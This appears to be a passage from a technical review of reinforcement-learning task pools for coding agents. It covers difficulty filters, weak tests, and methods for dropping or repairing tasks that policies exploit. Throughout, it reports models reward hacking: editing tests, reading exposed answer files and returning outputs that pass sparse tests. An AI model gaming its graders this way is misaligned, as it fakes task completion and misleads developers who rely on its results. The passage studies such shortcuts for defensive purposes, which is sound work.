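Liu and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on those 7,500 tasks and another on an equally large comparison set. The first model did better at all five points where they compared the two. They call the comparison set unfiltered, but they drew over 90% of it from tasks the agent had rejected. An ordinary unfiltered pool would contain about 42% accepted tasks, so the experiment probably overstates the gain from filtering such a pool. The comparison set also appears to have been harder, since the model mastered fewer of its tasks.

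Their test of stricter grading is better controlled. They took 4,889 tasks whose tests had accepted a wrong patch, strengthened those tests, and trained one model with the old tests and another with the new ones. The model trained with the stricter tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 updates. Each result comes from a single run, but the gap is larger than the usual variation of about two points between Liu and colleagues' runs. The tests added in the SWE-Gym experiment covered 28% of the tasks and caught only regressions. In Arctic-SWE, every task's tests had a known weakness and the new tests could also reject incomplete fixes, which may be why stricter grading helped there.

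The two studies agree about dropping tasks that the policy keeps failing. Liu and colleagues stopped sampling a task after three groups in a row without a pass. The average score was 53.2% with this rule and 53.9% without it. The rule saved attempts and had no measurable effect on accuracy.

Their results also suggest that better labels helped less than improvements to the training setup. By fixing faults in their training software and tuning its settings, they raised the same 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%, using the original R2E-Gym tasks and tests. Training on the 7,500 selected tasks, with slightly different settings, raised the score to 65.0%. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the model trained on the selected tasks scored 59.7%, compared with 60.5% for the model trained on the original tasks. The model trained on the selected tasks was about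 three points ahead on the Python tasks, however, and Python was the only language in its training data.

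## Why difficulty filters can favour exploitable tasks

The SWE-Gym audit mainly concerned tests that reject correct fixes. Tests that accept wrong ones can put a task that the policy can't solve inside the difficulty band, so a filter meant to select useful tasks may raise the share of exploitable ones. The argument has five premises:

1. A difficulty filter depends only on rewards, and a shortcut can earn the same reward as a real solution.
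2. If a task is out of the policy's reach, honest attempts earn nothing, so the filter drops the task unless a shortcut earns the reward.
3. The out-of-reach tasks that remain are therefore exploitable.
4. Few attempts at these tasks pass, so GRPO gives each successful shortcut a large advantage.
5. Training then makes the shortcut more common.

The first three premises are about which tasks stay in the pool, and the last two are about what the policy learns from those tasks. Evidence for either group of premises does little to establish the other.

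### A worked example

Suppose a pool has 1,000 tasks. The policy never legitimately solves 400 of them, and it legitimately solves each of the other 600 in 30% of its attempts. In each group, one task in ten is exploitable. On exploitable tasks, the policy uses a shortcut to pass 20% of the attempts that would otherwise fail. The developer runs the policy eight times on each task and keeps the tasks with one to seven passes.

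| Type of task | Tasks in the pool | Pass rate | Chance of staying | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of reach, sound | 360 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Out of reach, exploitable | 40 | 20% | 83% | 33 |
| Within reach, sound | 540 | 30% | 94% | 509 |
| Within reach, exploitable | 60 | 44% | 99% | 59 |

The share of exploitable tasks rises from 10% to about 15%. All 33 remaining out-of-reach tasks are exploitable, and every pass on them is a false positive.

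The share of exploitable tasks rises because the filter removes 360 sound tasks that never pass. The effect is therefore larger when the pool contains more tasks that the model can't solve. With 800 such tasks instead of 400, the exploitable share rises to about 34%.

The result also depends on how often the policy finds the shortcut. The table shows the share of tasks that are exploitable after filtering. In every case, the share before filtering is 10%.

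| Shortcut found in | 400 tasks out of reach | 800 tasks out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of otherwise failed attempts | 11% | 15% |
| 20% | 15% | 34% |
| 50% | 16% | 37% |
| 95% | 5% | 16% |

The filter favours tasks with shortcuts that the policy finds only some of the time. If the policy rarely finds a shortcut, most exploitable tasks that it can't otherwise solve still show no passes, and the filter drops them. If it finds the shortcut almost every time, the task's pass rate often exceeds the filter's upper limit. In the smaller case, the exploitable share then falls below its starting value.

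### What the filter adds to GRPO's own selection

Even without a filter, GRPO gets no training signal from tasks where every attempt fails, because the rewards in the group have zero variance. In the example, about 15% of the mixed groups (those with both passes and failures) come from exploitable tasks before any filtering. Filtering barely changes this share, because it keeps tasks with one to seven passes in eight attempts, which is also the condition for a mixed group.

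The filter increases the number of mixed groups from about 600 per 1,000 to about 940. Mixed groups from sound tasks and from exploitable tasks increase by nearly the same proportion. At the start of training, the filter therefore speeds up the learning of shortcuts about as much as the learning of honest solutions.

The filter does more harm once the policy improves. Suppose the policy learns to solve the 400 hard tasks in 10% of its attempts, and nothing else changes. Without a filter, the sound hard tasks begin to produce mixed groups, and the share of mixed groups from exploitable tasks falls to about 12%. A filter applied once before training has already removed those sound tasks, so the share stays near 16%. Among the hard tasks alone, exploitable ones produce 15% of the mixed groups without the filter and all of them with it.

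A developer can avoid this by filtering the full pool again during training, which brings back sound tasks when the policy starts to solve them. Filtering only the tasks that passed the first filter doesn't help.

### Weak tests and higher pass rates

The first premise holds wherever a grader accepts wrong attempts, so its importance depends on how common such graders are.

Rajan measured how often wrong patches could pass the tests in two collections of coding tasks, before trying to repair the weak tests. A model wrote patches that were meant to be wrong, and the project's own tests scored them. On 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (29%), at least one such patch passed. The model succeeded on nine tasks in the first round and five more in two further rounds, after reading the logs of its failures. On R2E-Gym, where the model wrote one patch per task, the tests accepted the patch on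 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result.

Both samples are small, and the 95% intervals run from 18% to 42% for SWE-bench Verified and from 10% to 49% for R2E-Gym. A task counts as exploitable when one of these patches passes, so the rates may be too high if some of the patches are actually correct. A more persistent attacker might also find wrong patches that pass on other tasks, which would raise the rates. A policy in training is not told to write wrong code, so it may rarely produce such patches.

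Rajan then compared pass rates on the 14 flagged tasks and the other 35, using 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Pass rates were 25.6 percentage points higher on the flagged tasks. Among tasks that people had rated as similarly difficult, the difference was 14.1 points (95% interval 11.8 to 16.5), and it was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions.

The interval is too narrow because it treats the submissions as separate studies, although they all attempted the same 49 tasks. Adding submissions doesn't make the 14 flagged tasks more representative. If pass rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points, the difference between random groups of 14 and 35 tasks has a standard error of 11 points, so a gap of 14 points could easily be chance. All 49 tasks also come from only two projects, Django and the astronomy library astropy.

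The comparison uses only passes and failures, so it doesn't establish that the additional passes came from wrong patches. They could also have come from simpler changes, because some projects may write fewer tests for these and the difficulty ratings may not fully capture how simple a change is. The drop from 25.6 to 14.1 points suggests that people had rated the flagged tasks as easier on average. If exploitable tasks tend to be easy, fewer of them are too hard for the model, and an upper limit on the pass rate may remove many of them. The comparison is weak support for the first premise, and it may count against the idea that difficulty filters favour exploitable tasks.

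### Shortcuts on hard and impossible tasks

The second premise holds only if the policy finds shortcuts on tasks it can't solve. Several benchmarks test whether models take more shortcuts as tasks get harder.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the best-controlled comparison. It tests agents on work such as processing data and searching logs. Each task has a standard and a hard version with the same shortcuts available, but the hard version has more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks. Agents that completed the work honestly typically needed 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones.

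All 13 models took more shortcuts on the hard versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3, from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last increase is too small to distinguish from chance, but the consistent rise across models is good evidence that harder tasks lead to more shortcuts. In sequences of tasks, the rate also rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the agents couldn't check.

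Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in text games so that software could record every use without a person or a model judging the agent's behaviour. Five models played three puzzles at five levels of difficulty. In Wordle, for example, the number of allowed guesses fell from six to two. For most combinations of model and game, the models used shortcuts more often at each higher level. Each rate comes from only ten games, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single increase.

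When Roth and colleagues made a planted shortcut in Wordle harder to find, the models used it less. A hard task with a well-hidden shortcut may therefore still show no passes.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the same method to 89 command-line tasks and again found more shortcut use on harder ones. It measured difficulty by the average time models needed, which could bias the result because a longer attempt gives the agent more chances to find a shortcut. But half of the first shortcut uses came in the first quarter of the attempt, so time alone probably doesn't explain the pattern.

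GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used shortcuts on 35% to 48% of these tasks when they weren't warned against doing so. That is well above the 20% in the worked example, though planted shortcuts are probably easier to find than accidental ones.

These benchmarks measure how often a model tries a shortcut, but a difficulty filter responds only to shortcuts that earn the reward. Thaman records shortcuts separately from correctness, and some shortcuts in the text games did little to help the models win. The results support the premise that models look for shortcuts on tasks they find hard, but the shortcut rates are not pass rates.

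The increase with difficulty also has a limited effect on the filter's results, because most of the change in the exploitable share comes from removing sound hard tasks. In the worked example, suppose the policy finds the shortcut in 12% of failed attempts on the easier tasks but still 20% of those on the hard ones, a difference similar to the one for o3. The exploitable share after filtering would remain about 15%.

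In the extreme case, a model can pass a task only by taking a shortcut. The programming problems in ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) are like this because their tests contradict the problem statement. When Roth and colleagues ran four models from 2026 on the benchmark, the models took shortcuts on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks.

If a training pool contained such tasks, a filter that required only one pass would keep most of them for these models. A filter with an upper limit on pass rate would drop those that a model exploits every time. ImpossibleBench therefore supports the second and third premises, at least for capable models on tasks with contradictory tests. The same four models took shortcuts on at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie, another coding benchmark, so the rate depends heavily on the kind of task.

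Tasks that are impossible by accident may rarely offer a shortcut that the policy can find. In the SWE-Gym experiment, the policy earned a reward on only 0.8% of its attempts at the mislabelled tasks it had never solved before training. At that rate, a task has a 6% chance of at least one pass in eight attempts, so a filter would drop nearly all of them. This is evidence against the second premise for that collection. The figure is low partly because the researchers had selected tasks that the policy had already failed eight times, and the policy was a 9-billion-parameter model, much smaller than the models that do so well on ImpossibleBench.

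### Tasks that pass only through false positives

The third premise implies that some tasks stay in the band only because the grader accepts wrong attempts. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found such tasks in MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. Before training, a model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. Zhang scored them with the original tests and with about a hundred additional tests per problem, and counted a solution as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the additional ones.

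On some problems, an initial check found that every accepted solution was a false positive. When the model later trained on these problems, making eight attempts per group, 77% of the groups contained both passes and failures, so a filter for one to seven passes would often keep such problems. These mixed groups averaged 3.8 passes, close to the middle of most difficulty bands, but about 95% of the passes were false positives. Only 15% of the mixed groups contained any genuine success, compared with 99% on problems where the initial check had found no false positives.

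This is good evidence that a difficulty filter can rate a task as ideal even when nearly all the programs that pass are wrong. But the additional tests are sometimes wrong too. A detailed audit of the false positives in the main experiment found that 48% (interval 36% to 61%) were actually wrong programs. The others included correct programs that a faulty test rejected and programs that ran out of time. The model may therefore have been able to solve some of the problems.

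The SWE-Gym audit is the main evidence against the third premise. It found that false positives made up between 19% and 36% of passes at every level of difficulty. That share should have been larger on hard tasks if many low pass rates came from exploitable tasks that the model cannot solve legitimately.

In the worked example, the expected difference depends on how many tasks are out of reach. With 400 out of reach, false positives make up 12% of the passes on tasks with one pass in eight, and 7% on tasks with four in eight. With 800, the shares are 43% and 16%. A gap of 27 percentage points would be hard to reconcile with the SWE-Gym results, but a gap of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

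The audit also missed accepted patches that were incomplete but broke nothing. Such patches may be more common when a policy can't solve a task, so the results weaken the third premise without refuting it.

### Whether training reinforces the shortcut

A single pass in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, whether or not the program is correct. In Zhang's training runs, every pass was a false positive in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, depending on the model. All of the positive advantage in those groups went to programs that failed the additional tests.

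However, the advantage need not be very large. On the problems whose accepted solutions had all been false positives, a typical mixed group had nearly four passes, each with an advantage of about +1. Large advantages go to shortcuts that the policy rarely finds, which are also the shortcuts that least often get a task through the filter.

Zhang's main experiment tested whether such rewards damage the policy. It compared two versions of the same training run:

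- One version rewarded programs that passed the original tests.
- The other rewarded programs that passed the additional tests instead.

The two versions were otherwise the same. In each, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 problems for 400 updates, and repeated this with five random seeds. Zhang then evaluated the trained models on 292 problems outside the training set, using the additional tests to decide which answers were correct. Zhang had decided in advance what the main comparison would be and that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points would count as small.

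The version trained with the original tests earned 8.4 points more reward during training. On the unseen problems, it scored only 0.2 points lower, and the upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points at 95% confidence. Both versions scored about two points higher than the untrained model, so a lack of learning doesn't explain the small gap. The evaluation used tests of the same kind as the additional tests, so it should have favoured the version trained with them.

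False positives did not become more common either, making up about 15% of rewarded attempts at both the beginning and the end. Their influence also showed no growth in longer runs of 800 updates with two other small models, although the results for one were too noisy to rule out a modest increase. This is the clearest evidence against the last premise, since the policy kept receiving rewards for wrong programs without producing them more often.

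A likely reason is that the policy had no general shortcut to learn. The untrained models already made many of the same mistakes, and the weak tests accepted them. On the problem that produced the most false positives, all 55 genuinely wrong programs differed from one another. When a group contains both correct programs and wrong ones that pass, GRPO gives them the same advantage, so it doesn't favour the wrong ones.

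The outcome can be very different when one shortcut works on many tasks, as in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues. The last premise is therefore much more plausible for a fault in shared grading software than for gaps in individual tasks' tests.

Thaman's comparison of two related models also fits the view that reinforcement learning can strengthen shortcuts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, took shortcuts in 13.9% of cases. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but then learned mostly from worked examples, did so in 0.6%. All of the training after the base model differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It also doesn't show how the developers filtered their tasks.

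Zhang's result is limited to short problems and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. In one exploratory analysis, the version trained with the original tests finished 1.6 points behind on the unseen problems whose original tests were weak. But a second model showed a difference of 1.4 points in the opposite direction, so this is not good evidence of harm.

Zhang tested whether a weak grader harms the policy but trained without a difficulty filter, so the experiment can't show whether a filter would have made the harm worse.

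### Measuring the effect of a filter directly

None of these studies compares the share of exploitable tasks before and after a difficulty filter, but Zhang's figures allow a rough calculation for a filter that requires at least one accepted solution in 16 attempts. The untrained model had no accepted solution on 21 of the 250 training problems and at least one false positive on 77 of the others. Dropping the 21 problems would raise the share with known false positives from 31% to 34%. The increase is small because few of these problems were too hard for the model.

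This calculation can't detect exploitable tests in the 21 problems with no accepted solutions, because a false positive is a wrong solution that was accepted. If the tests for all 21 would accept a wrong program, the same filter would lower the true share of exploitable problems. Any measurement that relies on the policy's own passes has this weakness, and will tend to make a filter appear to favour exploitable tasks even when it doesn't.

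Rajan's method avoids the problem because it doesn't require the policy to pass. A developer could apply a difficulty filter to a pool and then have a model write wrong solutions for random samples of the kept and dropped tasks. In the worked example, 15% of the kept tasks and 2% of the dropped ones are exploitable, so samples of about 100 from each group would probably be enough to show the difference. Model access in Rajan's audits cost between 12 and 41 cents per task. At those rates, it would cost less than $100 for the whole study, excluding the computing needed to run the tests.

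The result could overstate how exploitable the dropped tasks are for the policy, because a strong model may find a way to pass them that the policy would never discover. The developer would therefore also have to check the policy's own accepted attempts on the kept tasks to learn how many are wrong.

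## Dropping, repairing or keeping a flagged task

When a check flags a task, the developer can drop it, repair it, or keep it and deal with the suspicious attempts individually. Dropping takes the least work, but it can remove the hardest tasks from the pool.

### Answers that a model can guess

Some filters drop tasks whose reference answer and grader are both right, such as multiple-choice questions that a policy can pass by guessing. A policy that can't solve a question with four options still passes a quarter of the time, so a group of eight guesses contains both passes and failures 90% of the time. A difficulty filter would usually keep the question, and GRPO would reinforce whatever reasoning came before the lucky guesses.

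*Kimi k1.5* therefore had a model guess each answer without reasoning, and dropped the problem if any of a few guesses was right. The similar filter in *Prefix Sliding* allows eight guesses. If every possible answer were equally likely to be guessed, eight guesses would catch 90% of four-option questions, 57% of questions with a single-digit answer, and under 1% of those with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. The filter also drops problems that the model can solve without writing out its reasoning, but these are probably too easy to be useful.

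The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a broader filter based on the form of the question. It removes yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, questions with few possible answers, such as the rank of a matrix, and questions whose answer is unusually common in the pool, such as 0, 1 or π. The developers worried that a policy trained on such questions would learn to guess during its reasoning and would stop benefiting from longer reasoning. A filter on common answers also drops hard, sound problems whose answer happens to be 1. If a multiple-choice question's only weakness is its list of options, a developer can rewrite it as an open question, as the *Magistral* developers did.

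### Beam's stages in order

For command-line tasks, the Reflection Team describes these stages:

1. Automatic checks confirm that the environment builds, that the reference script passes and the do-nothing script fails, and that the sandbox doesn't reveal privileged information such as the solution.
2. A model judge applies more than 15 quality checks, such as whether the tests match the instructions. Human experts measure how well these checks work, and the team revises them when it finds a new kind of fault.
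3. A strong model attempts the task several times, and the team drops the task if every attempt fails. A judge reviews the successful attempts for shortcuts and for problems such as missing tools.
4. An adversarial agent with a list of known exploits tries to earn the full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution. The team drops every task on which it succeeds.
5. During training, the team drops tasks on which the policy finds a new exploit.

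The report gives few counts for individual stages, but professional office tasks are one exception. A model wrote them, and a judge from the same model family returned comments for up to ten rounds of revision. A model from another family then reviewed the accepted tasks, voting three times on five kinds of defect, and only about 42% passed. Either the first judge missed many of the writing model's mistakes or the second raised many false alarms, and we can't tell which from that figure alone.

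The team also repaired some tasks. It rewrote unclear software task statements and checked them again. It added the required units, precision and constants to science questions because judges had been inconsistent about answers such as 3.51 m/s when the reference was 3.5 m/s. When an office task had a credible shortcut, the team withdrew it from training until it was repaired and rechecked. One repair to shared software can fix many tasks. For example, the mathematics checker couldn't read answers written as "sqrt(13)", and adding support for this and other notation reduced false negatives across the pool.

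### Dropping three quarters of a pool

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested heavy filtering on TMax, a public collection of synthetic command-line tasks. GPT-5.4 read the instructions, tests and environment definition of 14,399 tasks and judged 35.8% of them fault-free. The most common fault, in 40.4% of the tasks, was a test that a wrong solution could pass. GPT-5.4 then made two attempts at each task it had judged fault-free, and the researchers dropped those it failed both times. This left about 3,500 tasks, or 24% of the original pool.

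They trained four Qwen models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the filtered tasks and compared the results with scores that TMax's developers had published for the same starting models trained on the full collection. On average, the gain from training on the filtered tasks was 106% larger on the Terminal-Bench-Lite benchmark and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The two teams' setups differed in some details, such as how they hosted the sandboxes. The experiment also combines a quality filter with a solvability filter, so part of the improvement may come from removing tasks that were too hard.

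The improvement is surprising because the quality filter was unreliable. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 120 of the tasks again without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. It found faults in 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had flagged, but also in 9 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had passed. Fifteen tasks is a very small sample, but if Claude was right, many of the tasks that the filter kept were still faulty. A filter may therefore help even if it removes only the tasks with the most obvious faults.

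Another experiment suggests that losing part of a task pool need not reduce performance much. Yao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on filtered tasks from four of eight subject areas. It solved 53.6% of unseen tasks, compared with 53.9% when trained on all eight areas. With about 800 tasks from two areas, it solved 49.2%, still well above the 32.3% it had solved before reinforcement learning.

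However, some flagged tasks looked easy to repair. One requires a web server that listens on 127.0.0.1:8080, but its test accepts only the shorter setting `listen 8080;`. Another has the complete answer in a sandbox file, `ground_truth.json`. Changing one search pattern might have saved the first task, and deleting the file might have saved the second. The solvability filter was also harsh, since GPT-5.4 has a 49% chance of failing both attempts at a task it solves 30% of the time.

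### How small false-alarm rates add up

A filter that drops a task after one flagged attempt needs a very accurate detector. If the detector wrongly flags a share f of valid attempts, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n valid attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^n

| False-alarm rate | 8 valid attempts | 16 valid attempts | 64 valid attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 8% | 27% |
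| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |

The last column corresponds to four groups of sixteen attempts. After that many attempts, a detector that correctly judges 98% of valid attempts would have removed nearly three quarters of the sound tasks that the policy always solves.

The same formula applies when a model judges a task repeatedly. One review of Beam's software tasks used three model calls for each of three criteria and rejected a task if any call objected. If each call wrongly objects to 5% of sound tasks, nine independent calls would reject 37% of them. A developer with millions of candidate tasks may accept that loss, but one who has bought a few thousand probably can't.

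As with disagreements between graders, a higher threshold reduces the chance of dropping a sound task. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, requiring three flags in a group of sixteen instead of one lowers that chance from 28% to 0.4%. But the higher threshold also gives a rare exploit more time to spread.

### Repairing graders during training

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared the options directly in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. They built 256 small code repositories in eight families, each with its own planted flaw, such as tests that the policy could edit or a readable file of expected answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 8,000 honest examples and 3,000 examples of exploits, to teach it some shortcuts. They then trained it with GRPO for 160 updates, with 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task.

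An automatic detector checked every passing attempt. It flagged attempts that changed the tests, read data files they had no need for or interfered with how the tests compared results, and it also ran the code again in a clean environment. The runs in the table used this detector in different ways:

- Dropping removes a task from the pool after any flagged attempt.
- Penalising gives each flagged attempt a reward of zero.
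- Masking leaves flagged attempts out of the update.
- Repairing keeps the attempt's reward but changes the environment before later attempts.

The researchers tested the final policies on 120 other tasks whose flaws they had left in place. Pass@8 counts only solutions that a separate grader marked correct. The first three treatments and the repair procedure never used this grader.

| Treatment | Exploits during training | Tasks left | Exploits on test tasks | Pass@8 on test tasks |
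|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 256 | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Dropping | 44.6% | 5 | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Penalising | 0.1% | 256 | 0% | 38.3% |
| Masking | 0.2% | 256 | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repairing each task separately | 0.3% | 256 | 0.2% | 44.2% |
| Repairing and copying repairs to similar tasks | 0.1% | 256 | 0% | 46.7% |

Before this training, the model had a Pass@8 of 24.2% and used no exploits on the test tasks.

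The filter dropped 251 of the 256 tasks by update 55. At 16 groups per update, the policy had attempted about 880 groups by then, so the filter dropped one task for every 3.5 groups. Flags on 2% of attempts are enough to produce that rate. Exploitation rose sharply at update 57, compared with update 72 in the untreated run. In the last ten updates, 69% of attempts were exploits, although the filter should have dropped any task where the detector flagged one. Either the detector missed these exploits or the filter stopped dropping tasks once few were left.

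The experiment is an extreme case because every task had a planted flaw. If only one task in ten were flawed and false alarms were rare, dropping the flagged tasks would still leave most of the sound ones.

Dropping flagged tasks also removes some kinds of task sooner than others. In the untreated run, exploitation emerged 2.4 times faster on hard tasks, which the starting model solved at most 6% of the time, than on easy ones, which it solved more than 35% of the time. Dropping exploited tasks therefore tends to remove hard ones first. Dropping tasks over false alarms tends to remove easy ones first, because a task with many valid solutions has more chances to trigger a false alarm.

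Penalising and masking keep the tasks but lose information. The detector sometimes flagged valid programs that were too slow for its clean rerun. Penalising gave these programs a reward of zero, and it affected more than ten valid solutions for every real exploit. Masking avoided penalising valid programs, but it left 18% of groups with no difference in reward, mostly on hard tasks where exploits were common.

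### How a repair gets accepted

In Lu and colleagues' method, a flagged attempt starts the following procedure:

1. A repair model, Qwen3-32B, reads the repository, the suspicious code and the detector's evidence.
2. It proposes changes from a fixed list, such as locking the test files, moving the expected answers out of reach or adding tests for unusual inputs.
3. The system checks that the task statement and existing tests are intact, that the suspicious attempt now fails, and that the reference solution and earlier unflagged solutions still pass.
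4. If the proposal fails a check, the repair model may try again, up to three tries in total. The policy trains on the repaired version from the next update.

The third step also protects against false alarms. If the flagged attempt is valid, an acceptable repair would have to reject it and accept the reference solution. The researchers argue that no such repair exists if the tests treat all correct solutions alike. Across two runs, the detector raised 448 false alarms, and the system rejected every resulting repair.

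That assumption holds for tasks where each input has one correct output, but not for many real software tasks. The SWE-Gym audit found many tests that accept the gold patch and reject other correct fixes. A repair model could add another test like these after a false alarm. If the earlier solutions resembled the reference, the test would pass every check in the third step, and the repair would make the task worse.

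The repairs used little compute. The best run needed 11 original repairs, and the system copied them to similar repositories 341 times. This took about half a GPU-hour, while a whole training run took at least 108 GPU-hours. Copying worked well because 32 repositories shared each flaw. Faults specific to one task, such as an unstated requirement, would need more individual work.

Lu and colleagues also tested flaws of this kind on 32 tasks with only two or three test cases each. In one, the policy had to calculate a number from an input. The tests used only the inputs 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so the policy learned to return 1 for every input of the form 2^k − 1, which is wrong for 15. To find such errors, the system ran passing programs on five new inputs and checked whether their outputs differed, and the repair model then added tests. Exploits fell from 22.3% to 2.1% of attempts,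 but Pass@8 on other tasks rose only from 31.7% to 35.0%, which is within the margin of error. This agrees with Zhang's experiment on short Python problems, where false positives that differed from task to task did little harm to the policy.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The results for repairing and masking differ by 8 of 120 test tasks. The probability of so large a difference by chance is about 4%, according to a statistical test that accounts only for the choice of test tasks. Every run used the same random seed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

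Four variants of the repair method all gave a Pass@8 between 44% and 46%: repairing tasks separately, copying repairs without knowing a task's family, working without reference solutions, and delaying each repair by 20 updates. With a delay of 50 updates, Pass@8 was 39.2%, although exploits stayed below 0.5% of attempts during training. Either early repairs matter for reasons other than preventing exploits, or results vary between runs by about as much as the gap between repairing and masking. The evidence that dropping tasks did badly here is much stronger than the evidence that repairing beats masking.

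The policy was also small, and its fine-tuning had included exploits. Larger models may find exploits that the repair model can't understand or fix.

### Auditing groups with few passes

A developer with a better but more expensive grader can use it on some of the attempts. Audit-LB, a method from Li and colleagues that Lu and colleagues included in their comparison, uses most of a fixed audit budget on groups with low pass rates.

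The advantage formula helps explain this choice. If one of eight attempts passes, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, so one audit checks all the positive advantage in the group. If seven pass, each gets +0.38, and checking the same total of 2.65 takes seven audits. The developer can therefore check more of the update per audit in groups with low pass rates, even if false positives are no more common there.

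In the comparison, the method made 12,160 audits over 40,960 attempts. Exploits fell to 0.2% of attempts, and Pass@8 was 40.0%, the same as with masking. The auditor was the separate grader that determines true correctness, and most developers don't have such a grader. With a less accurate auditor, false alarms would be harmful in these groups, because rejecting the only pass leaves the policy with nothing to learn from.

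### When dropping is the better choice

Dropping a flagged task makes sense when it is easier to replace than to repair. The Reflection Team's generator for command-line tasks discarded any task that failed its quality checks after ten rounds, since it could start another. Repair makes more sense for expensive tasks from vendors and for faults that many tasks share. Repairs also need to be checked, because a model may write a new test that contradicts the software, as Rajan found.

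Dropping flagged tasks also makes the pool less varied, a loss that the price of a replacement doesn't include. Beam's filters for mathematics removed proofs, questions with several separate answers, and questions whose symbolic answers the checker couldn't read. Each rule reduces grading errors, but together they leave questions with short answers that software can compare. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that training on such questions may be poor preparation for other kinds.

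A developer can look for these shifts by comparing the subjects, lengths and pass rates of the kept and dropped tasks. If one group has lost most of its tasks, repairing some of the dropped ones may be worthwhile even when new tasks of other kinds would be cheaper.

Some flagged tasks should stay as they are, such as a hard task with a known solution but no passes yet. If the developer can't inspect a flagged task immediately, masking the suspicious attempts keeps the task available but loses some information.

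### The order of the stages

If every stage only drops tasks and applies a fixed rule to each one, the order of the stages affects how much compute they use but not which tasks survive. In TMax, the quality check removed about 64% of the tasks, and the solvability check removed about a third of the rest. Suppose attempting a task for the solvability check takes ten times as much compute as reading it for the quality check, and the solvability check would also remove a third of the full pool. If reading one task takes one unit of compute, running the quality check first uses 4.6 units per original task, while running the solvability check first uses 10.7.

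The order of the stages matters when one of them repairs tasks. A developer who drops tasks with no passes before making repairs loses those that failed only because of a fault, such as the SWE-Gym tasks that the model began to pass after someone completed their statements. Repairs should therefore come before the solvability and difficulty checks, and any task that changes later should be measured again.

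The search for exploits comes at different stages in Beam's pipelines. For command-line tasks, it comes after the solvability check, which avoids attacking tasks that the strong model can't pass. For office tasks, it comes first, so the developers can revise the grading criteria before they measure whether a model can meet them. The search is needed in either order because exploitable tasks can pass a solvability check.

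Checks before training also miss exploits that the policy hasn't discovered yet. When Lu and colleagues ran their repair procedure only once, before training, it repaired nine of the 256 tasks, and Pass@8 ended at 20.8%. With copying, the repairs covered 192 tasks and Pass@8 reached 41.7%. Beam's adversarial agent might have found more flaws at this stage, because it worked from a list of known exploits and didn't need the policy to discover them.

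Waiting too long to repair tasks is worse. In another run, the researchers began repairs with a policy that had already learned to exploit the tasks. Exploits on the training tasks fell from 88% to zero within two updates. But after 80 updates with repairs, 86% of the policy's attempts on the test tasks, which still had their flaws, were exploits.
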